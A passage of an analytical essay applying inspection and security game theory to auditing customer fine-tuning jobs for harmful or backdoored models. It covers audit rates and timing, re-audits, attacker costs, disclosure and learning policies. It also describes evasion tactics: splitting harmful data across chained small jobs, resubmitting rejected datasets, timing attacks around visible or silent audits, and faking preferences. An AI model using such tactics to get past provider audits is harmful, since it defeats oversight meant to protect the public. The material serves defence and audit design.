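KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the changed model and the original. It measures how much evidence of a change each answer provides on average. At a false positive rate *f* of 5%, log(1/*f*) is about 3, so a change with a KL of 0.01 takes at least 300 answers to detect on average. A test that multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive answers and stops when the product reaches 1/*f* comes close to this minimum when *f* is small.

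The trainer collects a reward with every answer until the test stops the model. Its total reward is roughly the average reward per answer times log(1/*f*)/KL, so it does best by maximizing reward divided by KL. Harris and colleagues prove that a standard training method maximizes this ratio. The method rewards the model for what the trainer wants and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the theory determines how large the penalty should be. In equilibrium, the monitor tests for the model that this method produces. The trainer's problem resembles the choice of *r*, because a larger change to the model brings more reward per answer but earlier detection.

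They tested the theory with two small story-writing models that earned more reward for longer stories. The auditor knew the original model and the trainer's aim but not the resulting model, so it trained its own version as a guess. The table compares this test with one that uses the trainer's actual model and one that gives equal weight to several candidate models. All three tests were designed to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. Llama-3.2-1B had three reward settings.

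| What the test looks for | Stories needed, Qwen3-8B | Stories needed, Llama-3.2-1B | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer's actual model | 1.00 | 1.75–2.49 | 0–4% |
| The auditor's own guess | 1.08 | 4.40–6.61 | 0–6% |
| Several candidates, equally weighted | 1.02 | 6.23–20.36 | 9–20% |

Detection was fast partly because the training affected every story, and a long story contains a lot of evidence. Harmful fine-tuning may affect only a few kinds of answer. If 1 prompt in 100 produces an answer with a KL of 1 and the rest show no change, the average KL is 0.01, and the auditor again needs about 300 answers. Choosing prompts that are likely to reveal harm can greatly reduce that number.

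Unlike this auditor, a provider holds both the base model and the tuned one, so it can calculate the likelihood ratio exactly without guessing what the changed model looks like. But a test for any change at all would also flag an honest billing assistant. To separate harmful changes from honest ones, the provider still has to guess what harmful training produces, for example by deliberately training a model to answer harmful requests.

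How well that works depends on the guess. On average, each answer from a changed model adds the following amount to the evidence:

KL between the changed model and the original − KL between the changed model and the guess

If the changed model resembles the original more than the guess, this is negative, and the test will probably never flag it. For example, an auditor who expects longer answers could see a model give dangerous advice in short ones and grow more confident that nothing was wrong. A provider should therefore run several such tests, one for each kind of harm it expects, and divide the false positive rate among them. With ten tests and a total rate of 5%, each test gets 0.5%, and log(1/*f*) rises from 3.0 to 5.3, so each test needs about 77% more answers. All ten can use the same answers as long as the prompts cover every kind of harm.

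## Inspecting repeat customers and models already in service

So far, we have assumed that each job comes up for inspection once. But many customers submit several jobs, a provider can audit a model again while it is in use, and an attacker who fails can try again. The provider therefore has to decide when to audit as well as how often, and an attacker can wait for a good time to attack.

### When the inspector has a fixed number of inspections

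*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) originally described the game of the customs inspector and the smuggler in terms of arms control. The inspector might check items from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. The game has *n* periods and *m* inspections, and the other side breaks the rules at most once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if there is none. For a fine-tuning provider, the periods could be successive jobs from one customer.

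Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as possible. If no inspections are left, the customer can safely break the rules, so *v*(*n*, 0) = −1. If there is an inspection for every remaining period, the customer obeys, so *v*(*n*, *n*) = 0. In all other cases, the first period either settles the game or leads to a smaller one:

| | Customer obeys for now | Customer breaks the rules |
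|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector waits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. If the customer obeys at first, inspecting immediately scores −1 because it leaves the second period unguarded, while waiting scores 0 because the second period is still guarded. Suppose the inspector inspects at once with probability *p*. The average score is −*p* if the customer obeys at first, and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the customer breaks the rules at once. These are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the inspector's average score is then −1/3 in either case.

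Larger games can be solved in the same way, starting from the smaller ones. The general answer is

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / (C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*))

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. With ten periods and three inspections, this is −84/176, or about −0.48. The inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of 26%, slightly less than three in ten, to keep some inspections for later.

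The 0.48 is also the chance that an inspector who follows this plan runs out of inspections before the last period. The customer can do no better than to obey until the last period and attack then only if the inspections have run out. Von Stengel shows that the customer will do this if the inspector announces the plan in advance.

A provider can avoid the problem by auditing each job with a probability of 30% instead of giving each customer a fixed number of audits. It still carries out three audits per ten jobs on average, but the audits never run out. An attack on any job then succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 0.4 to the attacker instead of 0.48. With two jobs and a 50% audit rate, the attacker's average gain falls from 1/3 to zero.

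Hiding the audits works equally well in these two examples. If the provider secretly picks three of the ten jobs at random, the attacker can't tell when the audits have run out, and an attack is again worth 0.4. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that an attacker in this kind of game always does better by watching the inspections. A provider runs its audits on its own computers, so it can hide them fairly easily as long as audited jobs don't take noticeably longer than others.

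Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for inspections that sometimes miss a violation. With ten periods and three visible audits, the attacker's average gain rises from 0.48 to 0.67 if audits detect attacks at the auditing agent's rate of 56.2%.

The solution changes if the attacker has so little to lose that attacking is worthwhile even during an audit. The attacker is then certain to attack and is equally likely to do so in each period. The inspector's best reply is to spread the inspections evenly. Customers with throwaway accounts are probably in this position, so clever timing won't help against them.

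### Customers who attack more than once

Dresher also solved the game for a customer who breaks the rules as often as possible. Von Stengel covers any number of planned violations, each with a different reward. For example, a country might steal nuclear material several times and gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. The game ends the first time the inspector catches a violation.

In practice, the inspector doesn't find out about violations in periods without an inspection. Von Stengel proves that the inspector loses nothing by not knowing, because the best inspection plan depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many violations the customer plans or whether any have already succeeded. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward it would have brought. A provider with such penalties doesn't have to guess whether a customer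 already has a harmful model in use.

With ten periods and three inspections, an attacker who plans one violation gains 0.48 on average, one who plans two gains 0.80, and one who plans seven gains 1.19. The gains level off because every attempt risks getting caught, which ends the game. In a version by Sakaguchi that Avenhaus and Krieger describe, the game continues after a catch, and each further violation adds about as much as the first. The first version fits a provider that bans attackers, but only if they can't come back under another name.

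Von Stengel assumes that the attacker keeps the rewards from earlier successes, but a provider can take some of them away. When it catches a customer's sixth job, for example, it can re-audit the models from the first five and shut down any that are harmful.

### How quickly re-audits find a harmful model

A model that passed its first audit may fail a later one, because the provider has better checks by then. The provider may also have more evidence, since an attacker has to trigger a backdoor to use it, and the requests sent to the model may therefore contain the trigger that the first auditor didn't know. Re-audits could also find harmful models that stay in service after a provider stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs, as OpenAI plans to do.

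Once a harmful model is in use, the main question is how long the provider takes to find it. Diamond's 1982 model, which Avenhaus and Krieger present in detail, came from the study of machine failures. It assumes that a failure will happen at the worst possible time, so it applies equally well to an attacker who chooses the time.

Suppose a provider re-audits all of a customer's models every 90 days, misses nothing, and adds one extra audit in between. The attacker chooses when to put a harmful model into use and wants to keep it in use as long as possible. If the attacker can see the extra audit, the provider's best choice is to hold it on day 45. An attacker who starts on the first day or just after the extra audit then gets 45 days of use.

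If the audit is invisible, the provider can do better by picking the date at random. It draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and audits on day

90 × (1 − e^(−*u*))

This gives a date between day 0 and day 57, with later dates somewhat more likely. The harmful model now lasts 33 days (90/e) on average. The provider never needs to schedule the extra audit after day 57, because a model that enters use later has less than 33 days until the thorough audit.

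The next table gives the average number of days a harmful model stays in use if the attacker chooses the best possible start.

| Extra audits in 90 days | Visible, never miss | Hidden, never miss | Visible, catch 56.2% | Hidden, catch 56.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 33 | 58 | 51 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 | 42 | 36 |
| 3 | 23 | 14 | 34 | 27 |

The figures for two and three audits in the last column come from a formula that Avenhaus and Krieger believe is correct but haven't proved.

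Random audit dates have an advantage over fixed ones only if customers can't tell that an audit has taken place. If attackers can see the audits, the provider could even publish its calendar. With two audits that catch 56.2% of harmful models, the best dates are days 24 and 48. Perfect audits would be best on days 30 and 60. The imperfect audits should happen earlier because they may miss a harmful model, while the thorough audit at the end won't.

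No real audit catches everything, so a provider may prefer to skip the thorough audit and instead re-audit each model with the same small probability every day. If audits come every 30 days on average and detect 56.2% of harmful models, a harmful model stays in service for about 53 days on average before it is caught. An attacker who notices an audit learns nothing about when the next one will come.

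These figures hold only if each re-audit has an independent chance of finding a backdoor that earlier audits missed. If a check can't detect a certain backdoor, repeating it every month won't help. Re-audits should therefore use checks the provider hasn't already run on the model, especially newly developed ones.

#### Re-audits as a deterrent

In 2005, Avenhaus and Canty published a model in which the attacker's profit grows until the inspector detects the violation. As Avenhaus and Krieger describe it, the attacker sees each inspection and can decide after each one whether to start. Suppose a harmful model earns its owner *y* dollars a day and the owner loses *S* when the provider finds it. If a thorough audit ends each period of *T* days, and there are *k* extra audits with a detection rate of *d*, attackers stay away if

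*S* > *y* × *T* / (1 + *kd*)

The fraction *T* / (1 + *kd*) is the average time to detection from the "visible" columns of the table, and the penalty has to be larger than the profit an attacker can expect in that time. If a harmful model earns $100 a day and the attacker would lose an account worth $3,000, three extra audits in 90 days aren't enough, because the expected profit is about $3,350. Four extra audits reduce it to about $2,770.

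As in the earlier games, false alarms raise the required penalty, but only by about $23 with four extra audits, a 1% false positive rate and a cost of $1,000 to an honest customer per false alarm. The harm to honest customers is a much bigger concern. Four extra audits every 90 days is about 16 a year, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of honest customers would face at least one false alarm a year. A customer may already depend on the model when an audit flags it, so a person should review the evidence before the provider suspends the model.

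### What a late detection can still prevent

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between detecting a violation as early as possible and detecting it before a deadline. The IAEA bases its deadlines on how long it takes to turn material into parts for a bomb, since detection after that comes too late to stop the bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the deadlines range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

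Fine-tuned models have no official deadlines, but the same distinction applies. If someone uses a harmful model to write fraudulent messages every day, the damage grows steadily, and a provider that shuts the model down on day 30 of a planned 90 prevents about two thirds of it. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may get all of them in the first hour. A re-audit a month later would be too late, so the provider has to stop this kind of misuse before release or by filtering the model's answers.

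Re-audits therefore can't make up for weak checks on a provider's strongest models, which are the most likely to give dangerous answers that an attacker needs only once. They are more useful for weaker models that an attacker would have to use many times to do much damage. They also can't stop misuse once the customer has downloaded the weights, because the provider can no longer switch the model off.

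Even when most of the damage is done, a late detection can help the provider find the attacker's other accounts, warn victims, and add a new attack to those it uses to test its checks. Some of this depends on old records. If a provider kept a model's answers for only 30 days, OpenAI's default, and found that the model was harmful after 51 days, it would have no answers from the first three weeks.

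### What it costs to keep trying

An attacker whose job fails can open another account and submit a new one. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, the provider catches it with probability *pd*, and a caught attacker also forfeits *S*, which could be a deposit or the value of the account. Let *E* be the average total cost of getting one harmful model through. The attacker pays *c* for the first attempt. With probability *pd*, the attacker also loses *S* and has to start again, at a further average cost of *E*:

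*E* = *c* + *pd*(*S* + *E*)

Solving for *E* gives

*E* = (*c* + *pdS*) / (1 − *pd*)

If jobs cost $120 each, the average price in the auditing study, and a provider audits every job and catches 56.2% of attacks, an attacker with nothing to forfeit spends an average of $274 per successful attack. If the attacker also loses an account worth $1,000 each time it is caught, the average cost rises to about $1,560.

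| Chance of catching each attempt | Average attempts per success | Cost if *S* = 0 | If *S* = $1,000 | If *S* = $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | $150 | $400 | $1,150 |
| 56.2% | 2.3 | $274 | $1,557 | $5,406 |
| 90% | 10 | $1,200 | $10,200 | $37,200 |

A provider that audits 36% of jobs at the same detection rate achieves roughly the 20% in the first row. With better detection, the attacker needs more attempts and loses more accounts along the way.

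If failed jobs are free, as they are at Microsoft, an attacker with nothing to forfeit pays only $120 in fees for a success, however many attempts it takes.

An attacker who values a harmful model at *G* will make a single attempt if (1 − *pd*)*G* is more than *c* + *pdS*, which is equivalent to *G* being more than *E*. Because a failure changes nothing about the next attempt, anyone who finds one attempt worthwhile will also find it worthwhile to continue until one succeeds. Audits with these odds therefore either deter an attacker completely or only delay the attacker. At a 56.2% detection rate, five attempts produce at least one success 94% of the time.

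The value of *S* can also change over time. Much of what a customer loses in a ban is the chance to submit more jobs, and for OpenAI's remaining customers that chance ends in January 2027. They will lose less from a ban as the date approaches, although they would still lose the tuned models they already use. A provider that is closing its service should probably audit more in the final months.

### Linking accounts and datasets

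The cost formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. A provider can make this false by recognizing returning attackers. It can look for accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device, or whose datasets contain many of the same examples.

Suppose that after catching an attacker once, the provider has an 80% chance of recognizing each of that person's later attempts, and that a recognized attempt costs the attacker as much as a caught one. The other 20% go through the usual audit, so about 9% of later attempts succeed. With *S* at $1,000, the average cost of a success rises from about $1,560 to about $7,300.

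Many attackers would also give up sooner. After a first failure, succeeding would cost about another $11,800 on average. Someone who values a harmful model at $5,000 would still try once, because the first attempt succeeds 43.8% of the time, but would stop if it failed. Without linking, the same person would keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

Linking helps even more against an attacker who submits jobs from several accounts at once. With five accounts and independent audits, at least one harmful job gets through 94% of the time. If the provider can link the accounts and blocks all five jobs when it catches any of them, the attacker succeeds only if all five audits miss, which happens less than 2% of the time.

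Because audits of the same job vary, an attacker could resubmit a rejected dataset unchanged until it passed. A provider can prevent this by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, for each example in a rejected dataset and checking new uploads for matches. It doesn't have to keep the text, which matters for a company like Microsoft that stores only the verdict of its safety evaluations. Attackers can change their data enough to avoid a match, and may learn from a rejection what to change, but rewriting a dataset takes more work than uploading it again.

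Honest customers will sometimes match too. Colleagues share a network, a contractor may prepare data for several firms, and thousands of people train on the same public datasets. A customer who corrects a flawed dataset and tries again, as Microsoft and OpenAI suggest, will upload mostly the same examples. If the provider banned every account linked to a flagged one, a single false alarm could shut out a whole university department. The provider would do better to treat a link as a reason for a deep audit, which costs it a few dollars and delays an honest customer only briefly.

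## What attackers can learn and what providers should disclose

A provider that audits at random must decide whether to tell customers its policy (the probability of an audit for each class of jobs), the draw (which jobs it has picked), and the results (what its checks found in a job). Publishing the policy usually helps the provider, but revealing the draw in advance helps attackers. Reporting results helps both honest customers and attackers.

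### Publishing the policy

An audit rate deters only attackers who know about it and believe it. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe systems that have scheduled US air marshals since October 2009 and Coast Guard patrols in Boston since April 2011. The designers assumed that attackers watch long enough to learn how often each target has a guard, but can't tell where the guards will be on a given day.

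A provider can't be sure that attackers have learned its policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) examines whether a defender in this position needs a different plan. In games generally, it may. In one small example from the paper, a player earns 2.5 by committing to an even mix of two actions, but only 1 if both sides move at the same time, because that player then always uses the same action.

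In security games, the defender can usually use the same plan whether or not attackers can observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Fine-tuning audits meet this condition because each audit covers a single job, while air marshals don't because they have to fly out and back.

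The proof relies on the fact that auditing a class more often always helps the provider and hurts the attacker. Suppose a commitment leaves the attacker a better option than necessary. The provider could then audit all the attacker's favourite classes more often while keeping them equally attractive. The attacker would still choose the same class, but the provider would do better because of the extra audits, so the original commitment wasn't the best one. The best commitment therefore makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that Nash strategies do the same.

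The provider's loss can depend on whether attackers know the plan, even though the plan is the same either way. In the earlier three-class example with penalties, a provider whose attackers know the plan can steer them to the older model and lose about 4.67 units per attack. If they don't know it, they choose the strongest model 37.5% of the time in equilibrium, and the provider loses 5.25 units per attack.

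The theorem addresses how to divide a fixed number of audits, but not how many to pay for. When attackers are rare, a provider that hasn't committed may not find any audits worth the cost. The theorem also assumes one attack at a time, but an attacker with several accounts can submit several jobs at once.

An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows how much can change when the attacker can hit two targets instead of one. The defender has one guard for three targets. The defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked without a guard and 10 if it is attacked with one. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 without a guard and nothing with one. If the attacker sees the plan, the defender does best to guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time, which leads the attacker to hit the other two and limits the expected loss to 5. If the attacker can't see the plan, guarding the sensitive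 target deters nobody and reduces the loss there by only 1, so in equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded and has an expected loss of 12.5.

If audits rarely catch attacks on a provider's strongest model, frequent audits of that model could be useful mainly as a deterrent. In that case, the provider should publish how often it audits the model.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when guards broke the condition. With two or three attacks, it failed much more often.

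A provider should be more careful about publishing its detection rates. A table of rates for each attack family would show attackers which family audits catch least often. The table would do no harm if the provider had already mixed its checks so that audits caught every family at the same rate, but new attacks will usually make the rates unequal again.

### Keeping the draw secret

Suppose a provider audits 36% of jobs, enough to deter attackers who, if caught, would lose four times what they hope to gain. If it announced beforehand which jobs it would audit, attackers would use the other 64%, and audits would catch none of them. The published rate deters attackers only because they must expect that chance of an audit on every job.

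*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to a regulator in 12 successive rounds. The regulator checks four rounds at random, and the company overstates the figure by five percentage points whenever it cheats. When the company knew which rounds would be checked, it cheated only in the other eight and was never caught. When the selection was secret, a company that cheated in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed which four rounds to be honest in lasted 2.1 rounds on average. It could escape only by guessing all four checked rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

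These results apply best to a company that cheats repeatedly. A company that cheated in only one round would escape detection two thirds of the time, and a fine-tuning attacker may need only one success. The benchmark also doesn't assign payoffs, so it can't show which strategy a calculating company would choose.

Keeping the checks secret doesn't help if the party being inspected can weaken the evidence. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a regulator audits a company's report but ignores gaps that random error could explain. By basing its report on 100 people instead of 1,000, the company widened that tolerance from about 3 percentage points to 10 and hid its overstatement. When the regulator rejected any sample below 500, it caught the overstatement at the first audit. An attacker could similarly spread harmful data over several small fine-tuning jobs, each starting from the model that the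 previous one produced. A provider should test the combined data from such a chain.

Burnat and Davidson also tried a rule that audits every later round once the regulator finds a suspicious gap. This cut unchecked misreporting by a company that always cheated, but a company that knew the regular audit dates behaved well on those dates and never triggered the rule. A provider that audits suspicious customers more often still needs random audits to find them.

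Attackers can also find out which jobs were selected for inspection. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers attackers who learn from surveillance or an insider whether certain targets have guards, and finds that a key step in computing the defender's plan becomes much harder. A fine-tuning provider can hide any difference in processing time between inspected jobs and others, and limit how many employees can see the list of selected jobs. It should also finish an audit even if the customer cancels the job. Otherwise, an attacker who notices the audit can cancel and try again.

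### Warnings that reveal part of the draw

A provider could reveal partial information about the draw, for example by warning some customers that an audit is likely. Game theorists call this signalling. The provider commits to both its audit probabilities and a rule for sending signals, so customers can work out what each signal means.

Xu, Freeman and colleagues show in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that signals don't help the leader in a zero-sum game, because any information that helps the follower hurts the leader. Signals also don't help if every follower receives the same one, because the leader could do at least as well by choosing the best plan and staying silent. They can help when there are several types of follower and the leader can send each type a different signal. For example, ticket inspectors could make a separate announcement at each station.

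In the paper's example, a large firm has one research team and two products. There is a 55% chance that a start-up is working on product 1; otherwise it is working on product 2. A start-up working on product 1 gives up if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the team is working on the same product. For product 2, the threshold is one half. The firm can't reach both thresholds because they add up to more than 1, so without signals it drives out the start-up only when the start-up is working on product 1, which is 55% of the time.

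With signals, the firm assigns the team to either product with equal probability. It tells product 2 start-ups nothing, and they all leave. When the team is on product 2, the firm tells a product 1 start-up this half of the time. A product 1 start-up that hears nothing can infer a two-thirds chance that the team is on its product, so it leaves. Product 1 start-ups therefore leave three quarters of the time, and the firm drives out about 86% of start-ups overall. (Xu and colleagues give 87.5%, which would be correct if the two types were equally common.) If the firm has to rely on start-ups to report their own type truthfully, it drives out only a little over three quarters of them.

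A fine-tuning provider usually can't tell which type of attacker it faces, and attackers wouldn't report their type honestly. But it could still use warnings to deter them. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) studies an auditor who receives alerts through the day and decides for each one whether to warn the user and whether to audit. A warning can make an attacker quit even if no audit follows.

Suppose the provider needs to audit 36% of jobs to deter attackers but can audit only 18%. Without warnings, every attacker goes ahead, and audits with a 56.2% detection rate catch about 10% of them. Now suppose the provider warns half of all customers after they submit a job, including everyone it will audit. A warned attacker faces a 36% chance of an audit and withdraws. This stops half of the attacks with the same number of audits. Xu and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply here because it assumes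 that the leader, in this case the provider, can choose any plan, and this provider can't audit 36% of jobs.

If a provider warns customers before auditing them, a customer who receives no warning knows that no audit will follow. If withdrawing is free, an attacker can resubmit until a job goes through without a warning, which takes two attempts on average. Warnings therefore make sense only if the provider keeps the fee for withdrawn jobs, audits them anyway, or recognizes the same customer and dataset next time. A provider that can't do any of these should keep the draw entirely secret.

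### How much to report about a failed job

How much a failure report helps honest customers, and how much it helps attackers, depends on which details the provider includes.

The category of harm, which OpenAI already reports, is probably among the safer details to disclose. An attacker who trained a model to help with fraud learns little from being told so, while a firm that wanted a billing assistant may be surprised and will know where to look for the fault. The examples that raised suspicion, the exact risk score and the name of the check that caught the problem are much more useful to an attacker, because they show what to change and whether a change has worked.

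The earlier cost formula gives a rough estimate of what such details are worth to an attacker. In the example with $120 jobs and a $1,000 account at stake, one success cost the attacker about $1,560 on average. If a detailed report after the first failure halved the detection rate for every later attempt, the cost would fall to about $1,000. The halving is an assumption, but a provider could measure the real effect by giving detailed reports to some of its paid testers and brief ones to others.

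Attackers can learn from even a plain pass or fail result, as Vorobeychik and Li's work on classifiers showed. Delaying results slows them down. An attacker who submits one job at a time and faces a 56.2% detection rate needs 2.3 attempts on average to get one past the checks, which takes about two days if each result arrives after a day and about 16 days if it arrives after a week. But honest customers would also have to wait, and delaying only flagged jobs would reveal which ones were flagged.

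A reasonable compromise is to give full details from the automatic data screen, since every job goes through it and attackers can easily test it anyway. For a deep audit, the provider could report only the category of harm and offer to discuss the problem with a customer whose identity it has verified. An honest customer with a flawed dataset can then get help from a person, while an attacker who asks for the same help has to answer questions about the purpose of the data.

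### What customers conclude from silence

Customers who can see when an audit happens may also draw conclusions when none does. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know how capable its inspector is. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one chooses between two levels of effort, both of which produce more audits. The firm sees each audit, and the relationship ends if an audit detects a violation.

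Each period without an audit is further evidence that the inspector is constrained. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, every firm that isn't committed to compliance will break the rules after enough periods without an audit, even though an unconstrained inspector is trying as hard as possible.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose customers believe there is a 90% chance that a provider audits half of all jobs and a 10% chance that it audits only 5%. They then expect about a 46% chance of an audit, above the 36% needed for deterrence. After three jobs in a row without an audit, the expected chance falls to 31%, and an attack becomes worthwhile. If the provider really does audit half of all jobs, one customer in eight will go three jobs without an audit by chance. A single visible audit after those three jobs would raise the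 expected chance to 47%.

In Lukyanov's model, a clean audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which may weaken the inspector's motive to keep trying. The theorem doesn't show that a long silence is likely, and the silence it requires can be extremely long if players care a lot about the future. Its main use for a provider is to show that real effort may deter nobody if customers can't distinguish it from neglect.

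Hidden audits partly avoid this problem, because customers learn nothing from not seeing them. But customers then have to trust the provider's stated audit rate. To support that figure, the provider can publish the total number of audits in each class every few months, which confirms the policy without revealing which jobs will be audited next. It can also let an outside auditor check the random draws.

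Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average audit rate at full effort, and finds that a higher guaranteed minimum keeps expected enforcement stronger during a long silence. Under additional assumptions, the higher minimum reduces expected loss too. This supports a fixed minimum audit budget over one that is generous in good months but falls close to zero in bad months.

### What a provider can learn from attacks

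Providers can also learn, adjusting their policy as they find out which classes attackers prefer. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who chooses a new plan each round and faces an attacker of one of *k* known types, who picks the best of *n* targets under that plan. The paper bounds the defender's regret over *T* rounds, compared with the best single plan.

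If the defender learns each attacker's type, regret grows no faster than a constant times

√(*T* × *n*² × *k* × log(*nk*))

If the defender sees only which target each attacker chose, the limit is a constant times

*T*^(2/3) × *n* × *k* × (log(*nk*))^(1/3)

Halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds when the type is known, as in Das and colleagues' result for declared types, and eight times as many when only the target is known.

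The method starts by reducing the infinite number of possible plans to a finite list. For each type of attacker, the plans fall into regions where that type always picks the same target. Within a region where every type's choice is fixed, the defender's payoff changes linearly with coverage, so the best plan lies at a corner or extremely close to one. The algorithm only has to compare these corner plans.

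When the defender can't see types, the algorithm divides time into blocks and tries *k* carefully chosen plans at random moments in each block. It uses the attackers' responses to estimate how common each type is, and therefore how well every plan on the list would have done. Because the timing is random, the attackers who meet a test plan are a fair sample of all attackers in the block.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that learning can fail if the defender has no list of possible attacker types. However long the game lasts, some set of types can keep the defender's average regret from shrinking. A fine-tuning provider has an incomplete list at best, since attackers may have goals it hasn't thought of.

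Their defender also sees every attack, whereas a provider sees only the attacks it catches. A class of jobs with many attacks and poor detection can therefore look safer than one with few attacks and good detection. An algorithm that treated the attacks caught as all the attacks made would then move audits away from the first class, which needs better audits.

### Attackers who feign their preferences

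A provider that learns from attackers' behavior also gives them a reason to mislead it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that a follower can gain a lot by imitating a follower of another type, and *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats choosing a deception as an optimization problem for the follower. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of deception in security games in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*.

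In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target. The attacker gains 3 from hitting A unguarded, 1 from hitting B unguarded, and nothing from hitting a guarded target. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time. The attacker chooses A and gains 0.75 on average, while the defender loses 0.25. But if the attacker behaves as though both targets were worth the same, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then hits A and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5.

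Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to its maximin strategy, the plan that limits the worst possible loss. The defender can calculate this plan without learning anything about the attacker. In the three-class example with penalties, the plan is the cautious division of 79% and 21%, with a loss of 5.25. Learning the attacker's true preferences would reduce the loss to 4.67. An attacker that successfully fakes its preferences cancels that gain, but it can't push the loss above 5.25 as long as it keeps up the pretence. A provider that already uses the cautious division therefore has little to fear from deception, but it also gains nothing from learning.

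A defender can do better by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example with two targets, it could promise to guard B slightly less often than the learned plan requires. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack B to stay consistent, and would gain about 0.5. The attacker would gain about 0.75 by being honest, so this pretence would leave it worse off. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best such policy when there is a finite list of attacker types.

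In the simulations, ignoring deception usually left the defender only slightly worse off. The defender lost much more when one possible type of attacker had preferences exactly opposed to the defender's, because all the other attackers could then imitate that type. A provider can't rule such attackers out, so it shouldn't assume that its loss will be small.

Deceiving the provider also has drawbacks for the attacker. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies followers who accept a worse outcome now in order to mislead the leader and do better later. On a fine-tuning service, an attacker who did this would pay for jobs they don't want and risk losing an account on each one, while every other attacker shared the benefit. Isolated attackers will probably not try it, but a well-funded group that plans many attacks might.

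### Why some audits must be random

A provider that audits only suspicious jobs can't find out whether its suspicions are right. Suppose two classes of jobs have the same share of harmful jobs, but in the first month the provider happens to find two in one class and one in the other. If it then divides its audits two to one, it will on average find twice as many harmful jobs in the first class as in the second. These results seem to confirm the decision, but the difference comes only from the uneven number of audits.

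The remedy is to audit a fixed random share of all jobs, including those from trusted customers and from classes that the best division would leave alone. These audits let the provider estimate how common harmful jobs are. If a share *h* of jobs is harmful and audits detect a share *d* of them, the chance of finding none in *n* random audits is

(1 − *dh*)^*n*

With *n* at 1,000 and *d* at 0.562, the chance of finding nothing falls to 5% when *h* is 0.53%. A provider that finds nothing in 1,000 random audits can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.5% of jobs are harmful. The limit is about 3/(*nd*), so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 5,300 audits. At $5 each, 1,000 audits cost $5,000. At a 1% false positive rate, they would also raise about ten false alarms, and reviewing these at $200 each would add $2,000. A reviewer who dismisses real attacks lowers *d*,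 which makes the calculated limit too low.

The limit covers only attacks that the audits can detect, and it depends heavily on how well they do so:

| Detection rate | Highest harmful share consistent with no finds in 1,000 audits |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33% |
| 56.2% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 0% | no limit |

Attackers choose the family that audits catch least often, so the 56.2% average probably gives too low a limit. A provider should calculate a separate limit for each family and try each new check on its random sample. If it keeps the datasets and models from that sample, it can also apply the check to old jobs and find out what earlier audits missed.

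A provider can combine its random audits with its other audits by weighting each harmful job it finds by one divided by that job's probability of being audited. Four harmful jobs found in a class where it audits 80% of jobs imply about five in that class. One found in a class where it audits 5% implies about 20, though an estimate from a single find is very rough. If an audit detects a harmful job only 56.2% of the time, dividing by that rate raises the estimates to about 9 and 36. This method works only if every job had some chance of an audit, because weighting can't estimate the harmful jobs in a class that the provider never examines.

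The sample measures how many harmful jobs customers submit under the current policy. They might submit more without it, so even a year in which the audits find no harmful jobs is not a good reason to cut the audits.

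## A complete inspection policy worked through with numbers

In this example, a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month at $120 each, for $1.2 million in fees. Fifty of the jobs are harmful and get past its automatic data screen. A full audit, with all the tools Egler and colleagues gave their agent, costs $5. A pooled audit costs $10, and human review of a flagged job costs $200. The $120 is the average price in the auditing study, and the other figures are assumptions.

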